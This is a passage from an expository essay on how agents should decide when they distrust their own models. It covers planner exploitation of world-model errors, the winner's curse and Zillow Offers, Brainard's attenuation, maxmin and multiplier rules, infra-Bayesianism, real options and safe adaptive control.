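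No longer horizon is safe in general. Suppose one action keeps the agent in a state that pays 1 per step, while another has a 1 percent chance each time of dropping it into a trap that pays nothing. If the model swaps the two actions, the agent will choose the dangerous one. The one-step error is the same at every horizon, but the loss is not:

| Effective horizon | Value of the safe policy | Value of the policy the model prefers | Loss |
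|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 9% |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 50% |

The safe-horizon guarantee excludes only cases in which the model predicts a clear advantage for the worse policy. If the predicted values of two policies are nearly equal and the agent chooses the worse one, the real loss could still exceed ε, although the simulation lemma limits it to 2ε. The formula assumes the worst possible error of a given size, so most models will do better than it implies. It also requires a value for δ, which an agent can rarely measure for states it has never visited.

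### Remedies and their costs

The formula supports the precaution of planning with a shorter horizon than the agent cares about, especially when data are scarce. However, a shorter horizon makes the agent neglect slow benefits. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and returns 0.2 at every later step. An agent planning with an effective horizon of 11 values those returns at 2 and invests, but with a horizon of 5 it values them at only 0.8 and does not.

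Another approach is to train several models separately and average their predictions. This reduces only the errors the models do not share. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging them cuts the apparent value of the best of 100 worthless options from 2.5 to 1.1. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, the apparent value falls only to 1.9, and even an unlimited number of models would leave it at 1.8. Models trained on the same data are likely to share errors, and each extra model takes more computing power.

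An agent can also penalize unfamiliar states. MOReL, a 2020 method discussed in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, alters the model so that any transition whose prediction is too uncertain leads to a state the agent can't leave. The planner then avoids such transitions. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a milder penalty for robot policies trained on generated video. It scores how hallucinated each segment seems and reduces the influence of the worst ones.

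Such pessimism makes the agent pass up good options it knows little about. The agent may also never gather the data that would correct its pessimism, like a driver who takes a detour every day because of a bridge that reopened years ago. Some older learning methods do the opposite and treat unfamiliar states as promising, which makes sense when mistakes do little harm. The penalty also depends on a reliable measure of unfamiliarity, and a model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Worst-case decision rules extend the same caution by planning for the least favourable of several models.

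Finally, the agent can limit its search by comparing fewer plans or averaging several good ones instead of following the one with the highest score. It may then miss a truly excellent plan.

### Is the model or the search at fault?

If a plan fails, the planner may have exploited an error in the model, or it may have missed a good plan that the model would have rated highly. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (November 2026), Yin, Xie and colleagues tried to separate model errors from search errors. They tested three published world models on simulated tasks that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position, getting past a wall and moving through a maze. They counted a failure as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model, scoring rule and amount of computation, and otherwise as a model error.

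The standard planner for these models chooses small movements at random, five for each step of the model, and looks for combinations that score well. Because the five movements are independent, they largely cancel out, so the planner seldom tries a strong push in one direction. Yin and colleagues instead chose one movement per step and repeated it five times. Although the models were imperfect, failures fell from 135 to 61 over 1,188 attempts with each planner. At least 55 percent of the original failures were therefore search errors, or at least 38 percent allowing for chance.

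But the same change could also do harm. The planner in these tests executes the average of its best-scoring plans. Yin and colleagues also tried one that executes the single plan with the best score. Repeated movements helped it on the wall and maze tasks, but on the block-pushing task its successes fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. They examined 24 of the block-pushing tasks in detail:

| Planner, with repeated movements | Movements outside the training range | Predicted distance from goal | Actual distance from goal |
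|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best plans | 0.7% | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| Single best plan | 35.4% | 0.132 | 0.535 |

(The distances are medians, in the model's own units.)

The single best plan often involved larger pushes than any in the training data, and the model was far too optimistic about these. Such failures also count as search errors under the definition above, because a different planner avoids them with the same model. Search error therefore includes both searching too little and trusting the model where it has no data, which need nearly opposite remedies.

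### When others do the choosing

An agent that doesn't search can suffer the same effect if other people choose which of its estimates it acts on. In an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is often too high. This is known as the winner's curse. In a 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled \$900 million and the second-highest bids \$370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). The winners may have had good reasons to bid so much, but they could have won the same leases for less than half the price. The review also describes classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, in which the average winning bid was \$10.01.

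A company that offers to buy houses faces a similar problem. Suppose its estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and it offers 5 percent less than it thinks each house is worth. Sellers know the true value and will accept up to 5 percent less for a quick sale. If every seller accepted, the company would buy at an average discount of 5 percent. But only half of them accept, the ones whose houses it has overvalued, so the average discount is just 1 percent.

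If the market weakens and all the company's estimates are 5 percent too high, the share of sellers who accept rises from 50 to 84 percent, and the company overpays by 1.4 percent on average. It buys most when its model is most wrong, and it may mistake the extra acceptances for success.

Zillow, an American real estate website, ran a business of this kind called Zillow Offers. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its houses by about \$304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The division that included Zillow Offers lost \$422 million before tax in the third quarter and, as Zillow later reported, \$881 million over the year.

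Sellers probably contributed by accepting Zillow's offers more often when they were too high, since sellers often know about faults that a company can't see. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports that half of the estimates on its website for houses not on the market were wrong by more than 7.26 percent, or about \$29,000 on a \$400,000 house. That figure doesn't cover its offers to buy houses.

There are other explanations. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", and Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quoted an economist who said that the pandemic "broke our models". If Zillow's forecasts were too high for the whole market, it would have lost money even if sellers had accepted its offers at random. Zillow also lacked the capacity to renovate and resell houses quickly, which exposed it to price changes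 for longer, but it cited this shortage to explain disappointing revenue, not the write-down. Its forecasts later erred in the other direction. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) reported that it lost about \$25,000 per house before interest, which was much less than it had expected.

Comparing accepted offers with rejected ones for similar houses in the same month could distinguish these explanations. If selection was the main cause, Zillow would have overvalued the accepted houses much more than the rejected ones, whereas a market-wide error would have affected both. Zillow's published totals don't allow this comparison. They are at least as consistent with a market-wide error as with selection, and the two could have reinforced each other, as in the example of the weakening market.

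Zillow cut about a quarter of its workforce, and in October 2026 it agreed to pay \$212.5 million to shareholders who said it had misled them about the business (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay \$212.5 million to settle class action*). It did not admit wrongdoing. But it had ended the disastrous quarter with \$3.2 billion in cash and investments, and it could stop buying houses, sell the ones it owned and return to its main business.

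## Rules for choosing when the agent distrusts its own model

An agent that knows how large its errors usually are can shrink its estimates to allow for them. Many agents don't know this and only suspect that their model is wrong. Economists, control theorists and computer scientists have proposed several rules for such agents. Most give up some expected value to protect against model failures, but they differ in which failures they cover.

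### Brainard's advice to do less

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points. Raising its interest rate by u points lowers inflation by bu points, and other influences lower it by a random amount e, which averages zero. The bank wants to minimize the expected squared miss. If it knows b, certainty equivalence applies, and it should raise the rate by 2/b however much e varies. According to *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), policy models generally included only this additive uncertainty until the late 1990s.

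Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that the best policy changes when the bank is unsure of b itself. Let b have mean b̄ and variance σ², and let it be independent of e. For a target reduction of y, the expected squared miss is

E(bu + e − y)² = (b̄u − y)² + σ²u² + Var(e).

The middle term grows with u, because a larger change in the interest rate has a less predictable effect. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

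u = (y/b̄) / (1 + σ²/b̄²).

If b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the bank should raise the rate by 1.6 points instead of 2. It will then fall 0.4 points short on average, but the part of the expected squared miss that depends on its choice drops from 1 to 0.8. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes similar advice from the economist and central banker Alan Blinder, which is to work out the best policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less".

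The advice can reverse depending on what the bank is unsure of. Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) found that uncertainty about how long inflation persists can justify a stronger response, although uncertainty about other parameters calls for a weaker one. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this result to Craine (1979).

To see why, suppose inflation is x points too high. The bank can remove u points at once, at a cost of u². The remaining x − u points cost (x − u)² this year, and a share ρ of them persists and costs ρ²(x − u)² next year. If ρ has mean ρ̄ and variance σ², the expected total is

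u² + (x − u)²(1 + ρ̄² + σ²).

With ρ̄ = 0.8 and no uncertainty, the bank should remove 62 percent of the excess. If ρ instead has a standard deviation of 0.6, it should remove 67 percent, because any inflation it leaves might grow. Similarly, the ship in an unknown current gained from steering harder because the current enlarged any deviation left uncorrected.

Caution can also be self-defeating when other people expect it. A Banque de France article points out that if firms know the central bank will respond weakly, they expect more inflation and raise their prices. Suppose a shock would add 1 point to inflation, and the bank always offsets 80 percent of the shock and expected inflation combined. If firms foresee this, expected inflation settles at 0.25 points. The bank then offsets 80 percent of 1.25 points, which is 1 point. That is as much as it would have offset without caution, but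 inflation still ends up 0.25 points too high.

Finally, the formula assumes that b and e are unrelated. If the interest rate works best when other influences push inflation up, using it more can make the outcome more predictable. An agent can therefore rely on the advice to "do less" only if it knows where its uncertainty lies.

### Planning for the worst model on the list

Brainard's bank has a probability distribution for b. An agent that has several models and no basis for assigning probabilities to them can use maxmin expected utility. It works out the expected value of each action under every model in its set Q, notes the lowest of these values, and chooses the action whose lowest value is highest:

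max over a of min over q in Q of E_q[u(a)].

Abraham Wald used this kind of rule in statistics, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences in 1989. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) notes that several economists have recommended it to policymakers who find it hard to assign precise probabilities.

Maxmin explains the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing black could be as low as zero, so a maxmin agent prefers to bet on red, which has a chance of one in three. "Red or yellow" could also have a chance as low as one in three, so the agent prefers "black or yellow", which always has a chance of two in three.

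Maxmin would also help the dispatcher with two models of the bridge. Booking a ferry loses 4 points a day, but going without one loses 10 a day under the worse model, so a maxmin dispatcher always books. That is the right choice, and the Bayesian dispatcher learned to abandon it. But if the bridge actually closed on only 2 percent of mornings, going without would lose only 2 points a day, and the maxmin dispatcher would lose 2 more than necessary by booking. It would keep booking no matter how many mornings the bridge was open, unless it also had a rule for removing models from the list.

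Critics in economics have complained that worst-case rules call for overly aggressive policies. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, replies that they do not always do so. The bank's problem supports this. Suppose the bank knows only that b is between 0.5 and 1.5. Raising the rate by 2 points keeps the miss to at most 1 point, whereas Brainard's 1.6 points could leave a miss of 1.2, so maxmin recommends no attenuation. If changing the rate also adds a penalty of u², the bank would raise it by 1 point if it were sure that b = 1, but maxmin reduces this to 0.8. If the uncertainty is about persistence, with ρ between 0.2 and 1.4, maxmin has the bank remove 75 percent of the excess inflation instead of 62 percent.

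### Putting a price on pessimism

Maxmin gives every model on the list the same standing and ignores all others. The multiplier rule, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted from control theory, replaces this sharp boundary with a price. The agent starts from one model, q, and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution p. The opponent wants to make the agent worse off but must pay it λ points for each unit of relative entropy between p and q. The value of an action is what the agent gets when the opponent does its worst:

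V = min over p of {E_p[u] + λR(p‖q)} = −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(−u/λ) and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. Substituting this distribution into the first expression gives the second. A larger λ penalizes changes to the model more heavily, so it represents an agent that trusts its model more.

Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 5 and an action that yields 10 with 95 percent probability and −20 with 5 percent probability.

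| λ | Worst-case chance of −20 | Expected value at that chance | Opponent's payment | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5% | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | Gamble |
| 20 | 19% | 4.3 | 2.5 | 6.8 | Gamble |
| 10 | 51% | −5.4 | 8.7 | 3.3 | Sure 5 |
| 5 | 96% | −18.7 | 13.4 | −5.3 | Sure 5 |

At λ = 10, the agent evaluates the gamble as if the bad outcome had a 51 percent probability, so it refuses even after counting the opponent's penalty. It accepts the gamble when λ is above about 12.7 and refuses when λ is lower.

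The rule multiplies the odds of the bad outcome against the good one by exp(30/λ), where 30 is the difference between their payoffs. It therefore increases the probabilities of large losses by the largest factors, even when those losses are rare. But an outcome with zero probability under q stays at zero, because giving it any positive probability would make the relative entropy infinite.

### Treating every model as an approximation

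An agent may have several models and distrust all of them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived a criterion for this case from axioms. The imagined opponent can again choose any distribution, but now pays according to its distance from the nearest model on the list. With relative entropy as the distance, the value of an action is

V = min over q in Q of −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

The agent applies the multiplier rule to each model and takes the lowest result. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the listed models "structured" because each has a scientific or practical rationale. The unlisted distributions around them have no such rationale and serve only as a "protective belt" against errors in the listed models.

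The criterion separates ambiguity about which model is right from distrust of the models themselves. Suppose the agent in the example also considers a second model, in which the chance of losing 20 is 10 percent. The table shows the value of the gamble in each case.

| | Models trusted | Models distrusted (λ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One model (5%) | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Two models (5% and 10%) | 7.0 | 4.0 |

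With either ambiguity or distrust alone, the agent still prefers the gamble to a sure 5, but with both it refuses the gamble. Maxmin is the case in the table with two trusted models, so a maxmin agent is cautious about which model is right but doesn't allow for the possibility that neither is.

Taking the lowest result follows from an axiom of caution. Under this axiom, the agent chooses a sure option over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is better under every model, after adjusting for distrust. Without the axiom, the agent can average the results. With equal weights on the two models and λ = 20, the average is 5.4, so the agent accepts the gamble.

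Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that an agent who believes all its models are false can interpret each model's weight as the probability that that model is the best approximation on the list, since one model can be the best approximation even if none is correct.

### Distrust that grows with unexplained evidence

In these rules λ is fixed, so an agent whose model has predicted well for years is as suspicious as a beginner. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the evidence determine it. After t rounds, the agent compares its best model with the best-fitting distribution from a much wider class. Let L be the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the wider class. In the notation above, Lanzani's rule sets

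λ = ct/L,

where c is a positive constant. The agent updates the weights on its models by Bayes' rule and averages their multiplier values. If one of the models is true, L/t shrinks toward zero, so λ grows without limit and the agent ends up maximizing expected value. If none is true, L/t settles at the relative entropy from the truth to the best model, and some distrust remains permanently.

Lanzani gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A bettor considers only two possibilities, a 90 percent and a 40 percent chance of heads, and each round can bet one point on either side or not bet. The 40 percent model is closer to the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.081 against 0.311 for the other, so an ordinary Bayesian comes to believe it, bets on tails, and loses an average of 0.2 points a round forever.

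Under Lanzani's rule, λ approaches c/0.081. A bet on tails looks worse than staying out once λ is below about 2.5, so the bettor eventually stops betting if c is below 0.2. Betting on heads would earn 0.2 points a round, but the bettor has no reason to try it based on its models.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average payoff is never much below what it could have guaranteed against every possible outcome, and is close to the best possible if one of its models is nearly right. In some decision problems, a rule fails if its distrust reacts consistently faster or more slowly than this one's. The theorem assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, and the right c depends on the problem.

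In the long run, agents that react too slowly behave like ordinary Bayesians with a wrong model, while those that react too fast prepare for the worst outcome that their models don't completely rule out. Lanzani compares the agents that react too fast to people who expect even a short run of data to match the true odds.

Distrust can reduce the harm from a wrong model. The worker who mistook the average tax rate for the rate on an extra dollar worked too much. Under Lanzani's rule, the worker notices that the tax bills don't fit the model and reduces the income exposed to tax. In survey research that Lanzani cites, about 40 percent of people held beliefs that matched this mistake, but 20 percent fewer acted on it.

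In another of Lanzani's examples, distrust makes the mistake worse. A buyer bids for goods from sellers who know what the goods are worth. The buyer doesn't realize that higher bids attract better goods, and so bids too little. When the results don't fit the model, the buyer becomes more cautious, and the most cautious bid is zero.

The agent may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank whose model omits the extra variability of inflation under an aggressive policy. The aggressive policy produces data that the bank can't explain, so it switches to a conservative one. The model fits the results of that policy well, so the bank regains confidence in it and becomes aggressive again.

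### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the rest follow no pattern that the agent could compute. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state the rule for every second bit and leave the others open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability for every bit.

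Mathematically, such a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, here all those in which every second bit is zero. The agent assigns prior weights to several such sets and learns from experience which ones fit. Under each hypothesis, it judges a policy by the worst result the set allows. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can assign fixed probabilities to how objects will behave, but only a range of probabilities to what people will do.

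In the theory's guarantees, regret is the agent's shortfall from the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 from one action and 0.3 from another, the benchmark is 0.4, even if the second action would have earned 0.7. Regret against a stricter benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, grows exponentially with episode length in some environments. The agent can still benefit from a favorable environment, because if several of its hypotheses are true, its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value that any of them guarantees.

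*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved regret bounds for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. For a class of these problems with linear structure, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Appel and Kosoy tightened these bounds and extended the theory to problems with several steps, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

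In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which an efficient algorithm also achieves roughly √T regret. They proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would yield efficient algorithms for a large class of problems widely thought to have none.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind, built for simple repeated choices. In one experiment, an agent chose between two arms. The first paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which was guaranteed to pay off at least 40% of the time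 on average. The Bayesian agents it outperformed were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

In another experiment, one arm gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worse case.

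| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Whether that extra regret is reasonable depends on how bad a catastrophe is. If the agent only loses 1,000 points, a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe means an average loss of 15 points, which is less than the 40 points the infra-Bayesian agent gave up by being cautious. If a catastrophe ends the agent's prospects altogether, the caution could be worthwhile.

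The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees that researchers can currently prove for such agents "pretty weak". Its main objection is that a policy can do well against every worst case and still behave absurdly after a run of good luck, because a worst case would never include one. In the essay's example, an agent has learned not to touch a hot stove and assumes the worst about everything else. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If none of its hypotheses allows for this much luck, the guarantee doesn't limit what the agent does next, and it might touch the stove.

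A hypothesis that explains most of the good luck is enough to prevent this. The essay calls this an improvement on classical theory, which offers guarantees only when some hypothesis describes the world completely. But it finds no simple set of hypotheses that would cover the worlds an agent is likely to meet. The guarantees also don't cover worlds where a single mistake is permanent.

### Would a wider prior do the same work?

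Bayesians can reply that an agent worried about its model should consider more models. In the gamble example, an agent could give some weight to a model in which the chance of losing 20 is 51 percent. It would then prefer the sure 5 only if that weight were above 25 percent. Stating the weight makes the agent's pessimism explicit and open to challenge, and the agent can revise the weight as evidence arrives.

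A wide enough prior can also learn partial regularities. The same essay cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning that considers every computable sequence. If every second bit of a sequence is zero, Solomonoff induction learns to predict those bits, even if the others follow no computable pattern. But no real agent can carry it out. Kosoy answers on AXRP that averaging any collection of distributions just gives another distribution. An agent with limited computing power can use only fairly simple distributions, so it remains certain that the world is simple in ways that it may not be.

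Bayesians can also point out that, with a single model, an agent using the multiplier rule makes the same choices as one that fully trusts the model but dislikes risk, and values a payoff of u at −exp(−u/λ). One set of choices therefore can't show whether an agent distrusts its model or dislikes risk. The two agents' choices should start to differ as evidence accumulates, however, because a model's good record is a reason to trust it more but not to dislike risk less.

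Critics also object that the worst case depends on an arbitrary set of models. A maxmin agent whose models put the chance of losing 20 at 5 and 10 percent accepts the gamble. Adding a model that puts it at 17 percent makes the agent refuse, however implausible that model is. Replacing the set's boundary with a penalty is still arbitrary, because the agent must choose how to measure distance between models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give a version with a penalty based on squared differences, which values a gamble at its mean minus its variance divided by 2λ. At λ = 10, this gamble is worth 6.4 instead of 3.3, and the agent accepts it.

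A set that is too large makes the agent too cautious. If the agent in the example allows for every possible probability, it values the gamble at −20 and would accept a sure loss of 19 to avoid it. A large set can also leave out the error that matters. A dispatcher who plans for frequent closures has no protection against a structural error in the traffic model, and the cautious buyer who bids zero guards against uncertainty about the goods but is mistaken about the effect of the bid.

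### How much distrust is reasonable?

Calibrating λ is the best defense against the charge of arbitrariness. Hansen and Sargent recommend choosing it so that the worst-case model would be hard to distinguish from the agent's own using the available data. The agent then prepares for errors it could have missed and ignores those that would already have shown up in the data.

In the gamble, the worst-case model at λ = 10 has a relative entropy of 0.87 from the agent's model. If the worst-case model were true, about four results would usually produce odds of 20 to 1 against the agent's model. At λ = 20, the relative entropy is 0.13, and it would take about 24 results. An agent with 100 past results that fit its model can raise λ to about 35. The worst-case chance of losing 20 is then 11 percent, and the gamble is worth 7.7.

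By this standard, the agent should take the sure 5 if it has six or fewer past results and accept the gamble if it has seven or more, unless it can wait and collect more evidence first. Choosing the threshold of 20 to 1 still requires judgment, but it is easier to discuss than a value of λ alone. Lanzani's rule is closely related because it also ties distrust to relative entropy, but it measures how badly the model has fitted the data so far, not what errors the data could have failed to reveal.

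Calibration also allows for rare disasters, because errors in their estimated rates are hard to detect. The driver who underestimated how often the bridge was out needed about 830 crossings to discover the error. A driver with fewer crossings can't rule out the higher rate, and if a crash is bad enough, the multiplier rule will take that rate into account.

The agent gives up some performance for this protection even when the model is right. The robust controller, for example, had a larger guaranteed loss than certainty equivalence when the model was nearly exact. The calibration also depends on its data, so a long record from quiet days could lead the dispatcher to trust a model that fails when forty trucks arrive at once. No value of λ helps if the model omits the bridge's weight limit, because the model then gives a collapse zero probability, and the multiplier rule never raises a probability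 of zero.

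## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting for evidence

An agent that distrusts its model can often postpone a choice and collect more evidence. Waiting is most valuable when the agent can't undo a mistake. For example, a government has much more reason to study a valley before flooding it than a shopper has to study a coat that can be returned.

In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, showed that starting a permanent project now can be a mistake even if its expected value is positive. This happens when the benefits are uncertain and the agent can learn more about them by waiting.

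### Quasi-option value

Suppose a town can drain a marsh to create farmland but could never restore it. The project is worth 20 points if the soil is fertile and −20 if it isn't. Waiting for a soil study costs 2 points and reveals which is true. If the chance of fertile soil is 60 percent, draining the marsh now has an expected value of

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4.

If the town waits, it will drain the marsh only if the soil is fertile, so waiting has an expected value of

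0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10.

Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the agent postpones the decision. If the town waited but ignored the study, it would still drain the marsh and get 4 − 2 = 2 points on average. Using the study raises this average to 10, so the quasi-option value is 8. The town should wait because 8 is more than the 2 points it loses by delaying.

When the chance p of fertile soil is above one half, the quasi-option value is 20(1 − p), the expected loss that the study allows the town to avoid. This value falls to 2 points at p = 0.9, and above that probability the town should drain the marsh at once. If infertile soil meant a loss of 200 points instead of 20, the town would have to be 99 percent sure the soil was fertile before draining without the study.

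Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to business. The book compares an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. This approach is called real options.

For example, suppose a machine costs \$100,000 and will earn \$12,000 this year. From next year it will earn either \$18,000 or \$6,000 a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Buying it now has an expected net value of \$32,000. Waiting a year, and buying only if earnings turn out to be high, is worth about \$44,500 today, so the firm should wait even though buying now is profitable on average.

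If the high figure were \$28,000 instead of \$18,000, both values would rise by \$50,000 and waiting would still be better by \$12,500. If the low figure were zero instead of \$6,000, the advantage of waiting would grow to \$42,500. The firm receives the good outcome's later earnings whether or not it waits, so only the bad outcome affects how much it gains by waiting. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) credits this "bad news principle" to Ben Bernanke.

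Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value are equivalent, but later work corrected this. Traeger explains in *What's the Option?* (2013) that Dixit and Pindyck's value is the best the agent can do if it can wait and learn, minus the best it can do if it must act now or never. For the marsh, this is 10 − 4 = 6 points. The quasi-option value is 2 points higher because it doesn't subtract the loss from delay.

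The agent should therefore wait if Dixit and Pindyck's value is above zero, but a positive quasi-option value justifies waiting only if it exceeds the loss from delay. With a 95 percent chance of fertile soil, the town's quasi-option value is still 1 point, but Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero, so the town should go ahead.

### Overconfidence removes the reason to wait

The town calculates the value of waiting with its own model. Suppose 60 percent of marshes like this one have fertile soil, but the town's model puts the figure at 95 percent. The town values draining the marsh at 18 points and waiting at 17, so it drains the marsh and gets an average of 4 points, when waiting would have averaged 10. The error that makes the project look better also cuts the study's apparent value from 8 points to 1.

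The opposite error does much less harm. If the true chance is 95 percent and the town believes it is 60 percent, it waits and gets 17 points instead of 18. Waiting can never leave the town more than 2 points below the best choice, whereas draining the marsh can leave it 20 points below. An agent that doubts its probabilities therefore has a reason to wait even when its calculation slightly favors going ahead.

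Such doubts are often justified. An agent that compares many projects tends to pick one that it overvalues, and an agent whose models are all wrong can become almost certain of one of them. Either agent may see no need for a study when one would be most useful.

### Does waiting bring evidence?

Waiting is useful only if the agent learns something that could change its decision. Suppose the soil study is equally likely to be wrong for either kind of soil. If it is right 70 percent of the time, waiting is worth 4 points, the same as draining the marsh at once. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, an unfavorable result lowers the chance of fertile soil to 50 percent, which is not low enough to justify canceling the project, so waiting would leave the town 2 points worse off.

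In other cases, the agent can learn only by acting, and the action that would settle the question may be the dangerous one, as when a driver tests a bridge by driving onto it. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies controllers that must stay safe under every model that was plausible at the start. Such a controller commits when it first takes an action that would leave it no safe way to continue if some alternative model were true. The result of that action arrives too late to justify it, so the controller can rely only on information it had before committing.

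Saligrama's main example is a device that can tolerate only a limited amount of heating. In each round, the controller picks a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u points. The command also uses up θu² of the device's thermal headroom if the device is worn, but none if it is healthy. The headroom starts at d₀ and never recovers. A sensor measures the heating effect, which is θu for a worn device and zero for a healthy one, with noise of standard deviation σ.

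Until the controller has ruled out wear, it must keep the total of u² over all rounds below d₀/θ. Each round provides θ²u²/(2σ²) of evidence, measured as relative entropy. Adding this up gives a limit on the total evidence available before commitment:

θ²/(2σ²) × d₀/θ = θ·d₀/(2σ²).

The number of rounds does not appear in this formula. Gentler commands let the controller run more tests, but each test reveals less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

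Meanwhile, the evidence required grows with the number of rounds, T. Saligrama limits the chance of overheating a worn device to 1/T², so the controller needs about log(T²) = 2 log T of evidence before it can run the device at full power. With θ = 1, d₀ = 10 and σ = 1, it can collect at most 5 nats (units of relative entropy using natural logarithms), but it needs 13.8 for 1,000 rounds. It can typically reach odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of a healthy device but needs a million to one.

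If the device is known to be healthy, a controller can earn 1,000 points. One that always allows for wear can earn 100 by using a command of 0.1 in every round. Saligrama's theorem implies that when the device is healthy, any controller meeting the safety requirement has at least a 59 percent chance of never committing, so it loses at least 530 of the possible 1,000 points on average. With a million rounds, the chance of never committing is at least 80 percent.

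The result depends on how strict the safety requirement is. If the operator accepted a 1 percent chance of ruining a worn device no matter how long it ran, the controller would need only about 4.6 nats, and the theorem would no longer rule out success. Limiting the risk to 1/T² is reasonable if overheating would be a catastrophe, but not if the operator can replace the device cheaply.

Either of two changes to the device would remove the limit. If the device recovered 0.1 units of headroom per round, the controller could collect enough evidence in about 180 rounds. Or a sensor could measure the remaining headroom instead of the momentary heating. A single full-power command would then leave a lasting difference of one unit between a worn device and a healthy one, so the controller could switch the device off and wait for 28 readings to tell which it was.

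### Safe experiments that the agent can repeat

Saligrama also gives conditions under which a controller can learn safely and eventually perform almost as well as one given the true model. It must have an experiment that is safe under every plausible model, can be repeated from the same starting point, and provides new information each time. Small errors in the controller's estimate must also cause only small losses.

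A controller repeatedly drives a vehicle toward a wall and brakes as hard as possible. The goal is to approach as fast as possible without hitting the wall, but the exact strength of the brakes is unknown. The controller starts at a speed that would be safe even with the weakest plausible brakes, measures how quickly the vehicle slows, and raises the speed as its estimate improves. If it always chooses a speed that is safe for the weakest brakes consistent with its measurements, its total regret over T attempts grows roughly as √T, so its average regret shrinks toward zero.

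Certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the best estimate were correct, fails here because the best choice lies right at the edge of what is safe, as it does when loading a truck to cross a bridge with a weight limit. The controller's best estimate of braking strength is too high half the time, and the vehicle then hits the wall. More measurements make the overshoot smaller but no less likely.

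A small margin fixes this. Suppose the true braking strength is 1, each measurement has an error of 0.3, and the controller has 100 measurements. Subtracting 0.07 from the estimate reduces the chance of a crash on the next attempt from 50 percent to 1 percent, and lowers the speed by less than 4 percent.

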